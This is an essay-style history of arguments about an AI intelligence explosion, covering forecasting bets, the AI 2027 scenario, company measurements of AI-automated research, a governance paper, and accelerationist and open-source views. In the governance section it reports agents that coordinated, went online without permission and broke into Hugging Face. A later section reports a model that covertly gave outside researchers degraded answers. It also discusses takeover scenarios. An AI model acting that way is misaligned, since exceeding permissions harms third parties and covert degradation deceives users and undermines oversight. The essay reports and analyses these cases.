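Gwern is right that a smooth curve can hide a threshold, but a smooth curve is not evidence that one exists. Alexander compared the situation to walking a thousand miles across a gently sloping plateau. There may be a huge cliff just out of sight, and there have been a few cliffs before, but anyone who predicts one at the next mile needs a specific reason. He sided mostly with Christiano. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Christiano's test a 69 percent chance of coming true, about 4 points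 lower than before the debate. In a small survey of readers, the median moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 for Christiano to 9 for Yudkowsky.

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano both wanted to bet, but Yudkowsky expected the world to look fairly ordinary until it ended, so he could hardly win before then. They considered betting on the future revenue of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, but gave up because neither stagnation nor a great leap would have surprised Yudkowsky. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano later gave a 25 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 10 percent a year for four consecutive years before 2045, with automation clearly the cause. Four years of 10 percent growth would make the economy 46 percent larger, well short of doubling it.

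In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky found one disagreement that would be settled soon. It was about how well AI would do at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students with six problems over two days. Christiano set out the forecasts early the next year in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest would reach the gold-medal standard, within the usual time limits, at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16. Christiano separately gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth.

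Yudkowsky and Christiano staked their reputations rather than money. If the AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of evidence in his favour, because he had given that outcome twice the probability that Christiano had. If it did not, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92 percent and Yudkowsky had given it 84 percent.

Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, written just before the 2025 contest, noted that no AI had yet reached gold. Days later OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had done so. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved all but the last of the six problems. Google also reached gold. One reader thought at first that OpenAI's announcement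 did not quite meet the terms of the bet, but a public prediction market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

Christiano had written beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 percent to perhaps 50, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to perhaps 40, or somewhat less if the AI could not solve the hardest problems. He had also cautioned that few people had worked on proving theorems by machine, so there was no trend to extrapolate, and a surprising result in the bet would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded, profitable fields.

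The result shows that Christiano underestimated how soon AI would be good at mathematics. Yudkowsky did too, by less, and a reader who put the chance of a gold medal at 30 percent made a better forecast than either. Some readers had worried that a program could win gold by brute force in a year with easy problems, which would have made the result nearly meaningless. If OpenAI's description is right, that did not happen. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the method was not narrow or task-specific.

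But the bet was about a date, and smooth progress can still reach a given level early. Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard in July 2024, a year before the gold medals. Christiano's theory predicts that a slightly worse system like this would come first.

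## The case that it starts within years, inside the AI companies

In 2008, people argued about a hypothetical machine without specifying who would build it or when. From 2024, people who had worked at frontier labs predicted specific years and said that an intelligence explosion would start in the research department of a company like OpenAI. They made the case in long, free essays, and then on podcasts and X, where they reached far more people than LessWrong ever had.

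They expected a company to train a model that could do its researchers' jobs, then run huge numbers of copies to work on the next model, much as Shulman had imagined with emulations. Few still pictured a seed AI editing its own code.

People who made this case drew on trend lines and on what they had seen at work, and readers could check only the trend lines. Early in 2026, for example, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI might be only one or two years away from building its next generation by itself. He knew far more about Anthropic's unreleased models than the people arguing about this on X, but he also had an obvious reason to want investors to believe his forecast.

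### A decade of progress in a year

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI until the company fired him in April 2024. Two months later he published a series of essays, *Situational Awareness*, and discussed it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and said that this only required "believing in straight lines on a graph".

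The main line on the graph is effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power behind the best models was growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms added about as much again. These gains, along with some changes that made the models more useful, had taken AI from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2, in 2019) to that of a bright secondary-school pupil (GPT-4, in 2023). He expected four more years at the same pace to bring another jump of the same size, which he thought would take AI to the level of a researcher.

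Aschenbrenner expected the explosion to start inside the AI labs, which by then would own enough chips to run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers. He claimed that a million times the research effort would speed up progress only tenfold, because compute would be a bottleneck. At that speed, ten years of improvements to algorithms, a 100,000-fold gain, would take one year. He argued that automated researchers would get more out of each experiment because they could read every earlier result and check their code for bugs before running it.

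The weakest part of the argument is Aschenbrenner's comparison of models to a preschooler and a school pupil. Effective compute can follow a straight line for years, but the graph doesn't show how much of it a model would need to do a researcher's work. Aschenbrenner added the school levels himself, and a model can pass a school exam without being able to do a pupil's other work, let alone a scientist's.

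### The story with dates

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells much the same story month by month. Its lead author, Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before. He wrote it with Scott Alexander, the forecaster Eli Lifland and two others at the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit. Kokotajlo already had some credibility as a forecaster because his 2021 LessWrong post *What 2026 Looks Like* had predicted a good deal about chatbots. The new story reached readers well beyond LessWrong, and Vice-President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it.

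In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains its models mainly to do AI research. The models take over coding first and pick up research judgement, such as knowing which experiment is worth running, more slowly. *AI 2027* measures the effect by how much faster the company's algorithms improve than they would without AI.

| Date in the story | What OpenBrain's best AI can do | Speed of algorithmic progress |
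|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Help with much of the coding | 1.5 times |
| End of 2026 | The same, more reliably | 2 times |
| January 2027 | Run experiments almost as well as top engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Code better than any human | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Do AI research better than any human | 50 times |

The scenario also includes the compute bottleneck. By September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies, each thinking roughly 50 times faster than a person. Overall progress is also only 50 times faster, or about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, because the copies spend much of their time waiting for experiments. Superintelligence follows within months, and the reader chooses between an ending in which it kills nearly everyone and one in which people slow AI development in time.

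### What critics found in the model

*AI 2027* supported its dates with a statistical model. The most detailed criticism of the model was *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which a physicist who writes as titotal published in June 2025. Part of the model extrapolates from the length of the tasks that an AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate, as measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A task's length is the number of hours it takes a human. In one version of the model, each doubling of this length takes 10 percent less time than the last.

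A series like that adds up to only ten times its first step. If the first doubling takes six months, the task length reaches infinity within five years, whether the AI starts with one-hour or one-second tasks. (Ord's formula does the same when *p* is above 1.) So the date depended largely on the shape of the curve and hardly at all on what AI could do in 2025. titotal also complained that the authors gave little reason for choosing this shape, that it fitted past data badly, and that a graph they had circulated did not show the curve in their model.

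Lifland thanked titotal, corrected some errors and defended the shape of the curve. He argued that an AI that can do a one-year project needs few new skills to do a two-year one, and that an AI that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite score, so the curve has to bend upwards eventually. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the curve had started to bend by 2025.

Other objections concerned what happens outside the lab, and don't show that research inside a company would stay slow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that firms and governments take decades to absorb an invention, however quickly it improves. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that in *AI 2027* the leading AI gets vastly better at attacking people while everyone else's defences barely improve.

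The authors had never been certain about 2027. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the story came out, and it moved later over the following months. At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model with one that put full automation of coding several years later, mainly because the new model predicted less help from AI before that point. Early in 2026 the authors also graded their forecasts for 2025 and estimated that, on the things they could measure, the world had moved at about 65 percent of the story's pace.

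### The companies publish their own numbers

Until 2026, outsiders had little beyond anecdotes about how much AI was speeding up AI research. In June 2026, Anthropic published data from inside the company in *When AI builds itself*. As of May, its model Claude had written or co-written 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before early 2025, and each engineer was contributing eight times as much code as a few years earlier. Anthropic also had a language model sort coding problems by difficulty. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended problems, where even the goal was unclear, had risen from under 20 percent to 76 percent in eight months.

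Code is only part of the work, so in September Anthropic tried to measure the rest. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* distinguishes work in which AI collaborates with people from work that AI leads, which includes making the more consequential decisions. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, the figure GovAI cites, according to ratings by Anthropic's own models.

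The estimate therefore depends on Anthropic's models judging the work of Anthropic's models. It also depends on how the company divides research into pieces, since a quarter of the work may be much less than a quarter of the difficulty. If Claude did its share instantly and people did everything else at their old pace, research would go about 35 percent faster. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the work it does not lead.

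OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 6 September, adds up how long the research staff's AI agents run and reports 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. Until June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and judge whether the agent succeeded, leaving out cases where the classifier couldn't tell. Agents did better in July than in January at several levels of difficulty. But a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours, and researchers hardly used agents for high-level planning.

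In November, in a second post titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate varied widely by type of task. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing code for inference, the process of running a finished model.

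Anthropic's 26 percent is a share of all its research work, while OpenAI's 46 percent is a success rate on the tasks that researchers chose to hand over to agents. People soon quoted the two numbers side by side, as if OpenAI were ahead. But if researchers give the agents harder tasks, OpenAI's number can fall even while the agents are doing more of the research.

### How readers took them

Some readers thought recursive self-improvement (RSI) had begun. OpenAI wrote of "early signs" of it in its systems, and the Japanese company Sakana AI opened an RSI Lab. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued more carefully for a large effect, starting from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code and asking how much more research it implied (Kwa 2026).

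A reader of the LessWrong version of Kwa's post explained part of the reasoning. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every project needs fixed amounts of code and of other work. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could finish only twice as many projects, and so would write twice as much code. Anthropic's staff wrote eight times as much, so the other work cannot have limited them that strictly. A less strict assumption, common in economics, is that research output grows with the square root of the amount of code when the other work stays the same. Eight times the code then gives about 2.8 times as much research, and all of Kwa's models gave more than twice as much.

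This only works if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Another commenter doubted that, saying that people at their workplace could now try many more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. When code takes less effort to write, people can build things they would once have skipped, and most of those may not matter much. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR also disagreed with him.

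Other readers saw marketing. Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, found "some marketing" in Anthropic's June report, along with navel-gazing and many sincere beliefs. The analyst Michael Spencer noted that start-ups working on self-improvement were attracting very large first investments. When OpenAI posted its figures in September, Willison said that RSI seemed to be "their new AGI" and that the post did not explain the abbreviation.

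Marketing doesn't explain everything the companies published, though they do gain from looking as if they are about to pull ahead. According to The Decoder, Anthropic used the June report to argue that the world should have a way to slow down or pause frontier AI. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, notes that the September measurements came days after Amodei had called on the leading companies to slow down together. A sceptic can answer that even these warnings could be marketing, because calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful.

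A third group believed the figures but thought they measured the wrong thing. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, objected that an agent workday measures running time, and that an agent can run all day without discovering anything. OpenAI's post had similarly warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with these numbers and that its computing power had also grown. Some of the caution disappeared as the news spread. Fortune (2026) reported that several teams had stopped holding sessions to help researchers with technical problems because agents now provided that help, whereas OpenAI had written that one team had stopped and that attendance was falling at several teams' sessions.

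Much of this depends on how much faster AI improves when it makes researchers several times faster. Anthropic had reported that its staff were about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model in the spring of 2026, and estimated that they would need roughly ten times that boost to double overall progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, casts doubt on the fourfold gain but estimates that progress would double once researchers worked about five times as fast, a much smaller gain than Anthropic thought necessary.

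Staff surveys were a poor way to settle this. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier risk report from Anthropic, criticised the company's survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR had reason to distrust people's impressions, because in a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower.

### An outside estimate

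METR then tried to measure progress directly. For eleven weeks from August 2026, a small team worked with Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, at least on tasks with clear answers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to help from AI.

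The doubling is a rough figure. Other reasonable analyses of the same benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for that gap: earlier scores may have understated the ability of Anthropic's older models, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Readers cannot judge for themselves, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the removal at the top and gives Anthropic's reason, that the details could help its competitors.

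Part of the acceleration may come from a single invention, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, rather than from any loop. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures of AI capability, but that two straight lines fitted those measures best, a shallow one for older models and a steeper one for reasoning models. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but thinks that AI's help explains most of the acceleration by autumn 2026.

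If METR is right, Anthropic's rate for converting staff productivity into progress was far too pessimistic. At that rate, staff would have had to become about 40 times as productive to nearly double progress, and nobody has reported a gain close to that.

The result is also the best available check on *AI 2027*, which has AI doubling the leading company's algorithmic progress by the end of 2026. METR's central estimate is close to that. The two numbers aren't quite comparable, because METR counted every source of improvement and used as its baseline a period when AI was already helping a little. Still, the original story has held up better here than its authors expected when they revised their model. A harder test comes in March 2027, when the story has OpenBrain's AI coding better than any human. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents still failed at three-quarters of one important kind of coding.

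METR published a second document the same day, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

### The September paper

On 28 September 2026, between the companies' first figures and METR's assessment, GovAI published its paper on automated AI research. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Some of the people in charge of building AI systems were now putting their names to a warning about an intelligence explosion, which in 2008 had come mostly from people outside the field.

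According to the paper, AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years. One reason is that the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, has been doubling about every three months since 2024. If that continues, by mid-2028 AI could handle projects that take people several months.

The authors then estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a day. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, though the authors allow for a factor of ten either way. The companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

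The authors use growth models to calculate that if *r* stays at recent estimates and nothing else gets in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks.

That last number went into the headlines, but the paper treats it cautiously. It describes the evidence on diminishing returns as limited and the evidence on compute as mixed. It has only indirect evidence on the effect of tasks that AI can't do, and no direct evidence on the delay from long training runs. It says that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level an explosion needs, though newer systems are probably approaching it. It concludes that there is a "coherent pathway" consistent with what people know so far, which is a much weaker claim than that an explosion is likely, and it gives no probability.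 Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, wrote that according to the paper, self-improving models "will create" an explosion, then explained further down that the paper considers it far from certain.

The authors argue that governments should act anyway, because an explosion would move faster than lawmakers can. They want governments to start by requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models improve and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Independent auditors might work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear power plants. A voluntary arrangement may not be enough, because in METR's case at Anthropic the company could decide what the public saw.

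They also want governments to be able to slow AI development. They suggest making safety measures a condition of further development, limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period, and preparing ways to stop particular projects in a data centre, but they do not call for an immediate pause. Some automated research might have to run on computers with no internet connection. As a recent example of why, they cite a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on hacking tests set up a message board, got online without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also warn that governments could abuse the power to slow development, for instance by slowing every company except a favourite.

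The rest of the list is about preparing for an explosion that happens anyway. Governments would draw up emergency plans, rehearse a crisis in war games with other countries, and make sure AI used by the state obeys the law, so that a few people could not use it to seize power.

OpenAI's September post gives some early evidence of how well a speed limit might work. On 7 August the company restricted work on Astra, its newest type of model, because of signs that it might be dangerously good at hacking. Over the next week, the computing power used by Astra-type models fell by 59 percent in the training runs OpenAI tracked. But researchers shifted their work to other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. A limit on one dangerous model would probably shift work to other models in much the same way, unless it also covered the rest of the company's chips.

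## The case for speeding it up or opening it to everyone

Researchers at GovAI worried that governments could abuse the power to slow AI down. From 2022, two overlapping groups on machine-learning Twitter argued that this kind of power was the bigger danger. Effective accelerationists ("e/acc") wanted AI to advance as fast as possible. Open-source advocates cared more about who had it. They argued that if AI can improve AI, more than a few companies should be able to run that process.

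### A philosophy from Twitter

On 31 May 2022 a Twitter user announced having "just invented a new philosophy with the boys". Another member of the group, who wrote as swarthy, published a short manifesto the same day, which Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* reproduces. The name was a play on effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to calculate how to do the most good, many of whom were worried about AI. In the manifesto, swarthy grants that technology makes it easier to extinguish all conscious life, and that whoever first controls AI will have immense influence over the future, but argues that stalling progress is risky too and that nobody can stop it anyway. Swarthy defines e/acc as an attempt to make a "technocapital singularity" as likely as possible, technocapital being technology and markets taken together.

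In July, two more anonymous members, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, followed with the main statement of the theory, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and had since founded a company to build AI hardware.

By then the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had taken up the cause. Early in 2023 he joined the founders for a live audio discussion, transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Verdon said in the discussion that he had wanted to spread optimism because talented friends had read too much LessWrong and become depressed about the future. The founders posted bare principles, which made their position hard to pin down. According to bayeslord, they did this because they were too busy to write 50,000-word rebuttals for LessWrong, and they found that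 it gave critics less to attack.

Much of this would have been familiar to readers of the Extropians mailing list. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), a long-time extropian wrote that e/acc felt to him like the list had in the 1990s and covered the same subjects, from mind uploading to settling space. Verdon named his company Extropic. The credit in the July notes goes to physicists and the philosopher Nick Land rather than the Extropians, so e/acc may share the Extropians' temperament more than it borrows their doctrine. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson also came from the list, and according to *A double feature on the Extropians*, a post on the EA Forum, a surprising amount of the modern debate about AI risk was already in its archive.

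### The will of the universe

The argument in the notes goes roughly like this:

1. Matter with a source of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that capture more energy and turn it into heat.
2. Life, intelligence, companies and capitalism are all products of this tendency.
3. Physics therefore favours futures with larger and smarter civilisations.
4. A system adapts fastest when it tries many different things, and central control reduces the variety.
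5. So people should help the process along and resist attempts to control it from above.

Step 4 relies on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that the average fitness of a population rises in proportion to how much fitness varies within it. Suppose half of an economy consists of firms that grow by 10 percent a year and the other half of firms that don't grow. Average growth starts at 5 percent, but after ten years the growing firms make up 72 percent of the economy and average growth has risen to 7.2 percent. If every firm had grown at 5 percent, the average would have stayed at 5 percent.

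This is a good reason to let firms experiment, as long as a failed experiment hurts only the firm that tried it. But people who fear an intelligence explosion worry about an experiment that destroys all the others, and more variety makes such an experiment more likely. Verdon accepted in the Twitter discussion that variety has more potential for harm as well as for good, but he did not explain what happens if the harm is permanent.

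Step 5 has a different problem, which a commenter in the EA Forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc* called the naturalistic fallacy, because the universe's tendency to do something doesn't make it good. A reader of the notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants the nitrogen in her body back. Verdon usually answers that thermodynamics is like gravity, which you have to obey whether or not you believe in it. But if so, it would operate without a movement to help it.

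A better case for acceleration needs no physics. Andreessen said that the main problem of the past 50 years had been too little change, and that slow progress does enormous harm because people go without gains in welfare they could have had. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What is up with e/acc* thought that most supporters simply believed this, and saw a ban on AI as much like a ban on penicillin. By this account, they considered a rogue AI so unlikely that the lives AI would save far outweighed the expected deaths. This ordinary weighing of benefits against harms depends mostly on the probability of disaster. Verdon has put that probability at "zero or near zero", according to Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. Yet he has also argued that the future is too chaotic for anyone to estimate such a probability, which would rule out his own estimate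 too.

### One big exponential

Verdon doubts that there will be a sudden takeoff. In a Lex Fridman Podcast interview, published as *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he said he expected "just one big exponential", with no point at which the curve goes to infinity. In Ord's formula, this is the case where *p* equals 1. Verdon explained that AI's success attracts more people, resources and intelligence to AI research, but he gave no reason why this feedback loop should produce a *p* of 1 rather than, say, 1.2.

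He also argued that physics limits growth. He had used AI to engineer matter for nearly a decade, and he thought that people who expected a new AI to start assembling tiny robots had no idea how hard that was. The AI would need a great many measurements, from either nature or accurate and expensive simulations. This is a serious objection to the idea that a superintelligence could quickly transform the physical world. It has less force against a software intelligence explosion, because the experiments needed to improve AI software run on chips that the companies already own.

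The ultimate limits on AI progress seem to be a long way off. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that AI's share of the world's electricity could rise perhaps 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could increase the energy people capture about 3,000-fold. Together these would give AI 300,000 times as much energy as now, even without solar power in space.

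Andreessen, crediting the idea to Land, said the intelligence explosion began three or four hundred years ago, when science, technology and financial markets started to reinforce one another. In this view, a modern company is already a crude AI made of people and machines. Chollet and Chiang had also attributed the improvement to civilisation, but they used this to argue against an explosion inside one machine. The accelerationists used it to argue that the explosion is already under way and has mostly been good for people. They tend to doubt that a sudden, local explosion will happen, but they welcome a long, shared one.

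The rest of their case depends on this being true. Markets and trial and error correct mistakes only if people have time to notice them. Verdon compared market selection to how people turned wolves into dogs, since customers pay to run the AIs they find useful. But a model that a company uses internally to build its next model has no outside customers, and AI's share of that work has been rising in a matter of months.

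### Whether people have to survive

The notes declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that minds need not run on brains, and predict that intelligence will have to move into machines to reach the stars. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, wrote in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* (2023) that he was confident Verdon would accept human extinction in exchange for growth, but that only about 15 percent of people with "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles endorsed that view in surveys. He also reported that Yudkowsky saw little to debate with Verdon, because they seemed to agree on what would happen and disagree only on whether it would be terrible.

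Several readers thought this was unfair to Verdon. The notes also predict that intelligent machines without consciousness would lose out to conscious ones, so he does not envision an AI that murders everyone and values nothing. One reader quoted a friend who called e/acc "alignment by default", the belief that AI will turn out well without special effort. Verdon told Fridman that people would most likely merge with AI rather than be replaced by it. If the readers are right, he and Yudkowsky do disagree about what will happen, because Yudkowsky thinks an intelligent machine could want almost anything, whereas Verdon expects competition to favour minds worth having. Another commenter asked for evidence on both sides but received little.

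### Keeping capabilities level

Verdon considered the concentration of AI in very few companies one of the biggest existential risks, especially if those companies worked with the government. He called safety "the perfect cover" for this concentration, because someone can always ask for more surveillance to make the world a little safer. According to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), by late 2024 he was discussing a "Second Amendment for AI", by analogy with the American right to bear arms.

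The danger could be real even though companies can benefit from rules that keep out competitors. The accelerationists had commercial interests too, since Verdon was selling AI hardware and Andreessen was investing in technology. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the writer Molly White described both e/acc and EA as a thin philosophical veneer on the industry's usual impulses.

The argument for openness is stronger when it leaves motives out. In the Twitter discussion, bayeslord called the goal "alpha dissipation", after "alpha", the traders' word for an edge over the market. A criminal who builds or steals a model far ahead of what everyone else has gains a huge advantage, but if the best models spread as they improve, the rest of society can adapt at the same pace. In bayeslord's view, no central body could upgrade the defences of a whole civilisation, so people everywhere need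 the tools to do it themselves. Verdon wanted open models to stay close behind the leading ones so that no company could dominate the market.

But bayeslord said AI would spread only if making models bigger soon stopped making them much better, because ordinary people's computers would then be enough. If bigger models kept getting better, AI would become more centralised, which looks closer to what happened. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) points out that AI systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres, and warns that power could by default end up with a few organisations or with the AI itself.

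The programmer Jeremy Howard argued for openness without the cosmic philosophy. In *What on earth is going on with AI?*, he explains that he and his wife Rachel used their own money to start fast.ai, which offers free courses and software, because they wanted a wide variety of people to understand AI. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) opposed proposals to license powerful models. He argued that licensing would not stop groups rich enough to train their own models or ruthless enough to steal them, and that those groups could become more powerful than any state. Because large differences in power have historically led to violence and subjugation, he thought licensing would help create the danger it was meant to prevent.

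### Howard's rule for the leader

Three years later, Howard applied this to recursive self-improvement. In June 2026, soon after calling for an option to pause frontier AI, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page document about it. Willison (2026) reproduces part of the document. Anthropic had made the model less effective at helping outsiders develop frontier language models, without telling them when this was happening. It expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Willison disliked the idea of a model that silently corrupts its answers. Anthropic backed down after an outcry from researchers.

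On 10 June, Howard posted a thread on what a company that wanted to slow self-improvement ought to do instead. His reasoning, with the steps filled in, was:

1. Suppose that recursive self-improvement should slow down.
2. The frontier is wherever the best model is.
3. If the company with the best model doesn't use it for frontier research, that company won't push the frontier forward.
4. If everyone else can use it, they can catch up, which also prevents a dangerous imbalance of power.
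5. Anthropic did the reverse, using its best model for its own research while hindering others.
6. So Anthropic was speeding up the frontier and increasing the imbalance.

Howard does not accept the first premise himself. He added that he was only showing what followed from Anthropic's position, and that self-improvement should be opened up and democratised as much as possible.

The frontier would keep moving under his rule, though he thought it would stand still "by definition". Suppose the leader's model scores 100 on some scale and a rival's scores 90. With the leader's model to help, the rival might build one that scores 105. The rule then applies to the rival instead, and the old leader is free to use the 105 model to build one that scores 110, and so on. No company uses its own best model to build the next one, but AI still helps to build better AI, and the frontier pauses only until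 the runner-up overtakes the leader.

The rule would address power more than speed, because no company could use its lead to extend it. Howard's criticism of Anthropic is also most convincing on this point. A company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can, without contradicting itself, ask everyone to slow down together while refusing to stop alone. But outsiders then have to trust the company's opinion of itself, and secretly giving them worse answers undermines that trust.

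### Whether wide access is safer

Openness is a remedy for misuse of power by whoever controls AI, but it does much less if nobody controls it. Anthropic warned in its June report that full self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control of AI systems. If that happens because nobody knows how to build a safe successor, a thousand groups running the self-improvement loop have the same problem as one group, with more chances to make a mistake.

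The EA Forum thread on e/acc also raises the "unilateralist's curse", which is that the more people can do something harmful, the more likely it is that one of them will. If each group with a dangerous model has a one in a thousand chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, the annual risk is about 0.5 percent with five groups and 63 percent with a thousand. Bayeslord would answer that the chance for each group falls as everyone else's defences improve. That may be true of hacking, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix the flaws first. It is harder to believe of an engineered virus, because a model can design one faster than people can make and distribute a vaccine.

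Open release may also speed up everyone's progress, and the accelerationists agree that it does. Verdon said in the Twitter discussion that millions of teams experimenting with models would always beat 200 researchers in San Francisco. Amjad Masad, who runs the programming company Replit, thought the lack of an open model as good as GPT-3 had held the technology back by years. Howard's rule works only if sharing the best model doesn't advance the frontier, but Verdon recommends sharing because he thinks it would advance the frontier faster.

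The effect of openness also depends on how much compute AI research needs. If experiments take enormous numbers of chips, the companies that own the data centres keep control of the loop in which AI improves AI, even when everyone has the best model. If experiments take few chips, releasing the model spreads that control, but it is also dangerous because anyone can then start a runaway process on rented chips.

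### What the opponents have in common

According to Language Log's *Effective X*, Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, said that effective altruists and effective accelerationists were mostly the same people, divided by a value judgement. White noticed that both groups assumed superhuman AI was close, and she thought this assumption distracted people from the harm AI was already doing to workers and artists.

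Open-source advocates also share Yudkowsky's 2008 premise that a small lead can grow until nobody can catch up. Their fear of a few companies controlling the self-improvement loop is most urgent if that premise is true. If innovations leak, as Hanson argued, rivals will keep up without much help. GovAI researchers also fear concentrated power.

Some people worry about both the risk from open models and the concentration of power in AI companies, so the debate doesn't divide neatly into two camps. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) treats the two as separate questions, and Konwinski raises both in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). He accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but objects to a handful of private companies deciding who may work on frontier AI. He rejects "openness at all costs" and proposes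 a research commons with enough resources to compete with the companies. Someone would still have to decide who could use the commons and for what.

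## Which objections AI progress retired

Accelerationists, open-source advocates and people who wanted to slow AI down all assumed that AI would become very powerful. In 2011 people still disputed that. That November, *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (lukeprog, 2011) listed thirteen objections on LessWrong and answered each one. lukeprog was Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI for the next few years. He wrote the list before anyone knew how AI would develop, so it is a useful baseline.

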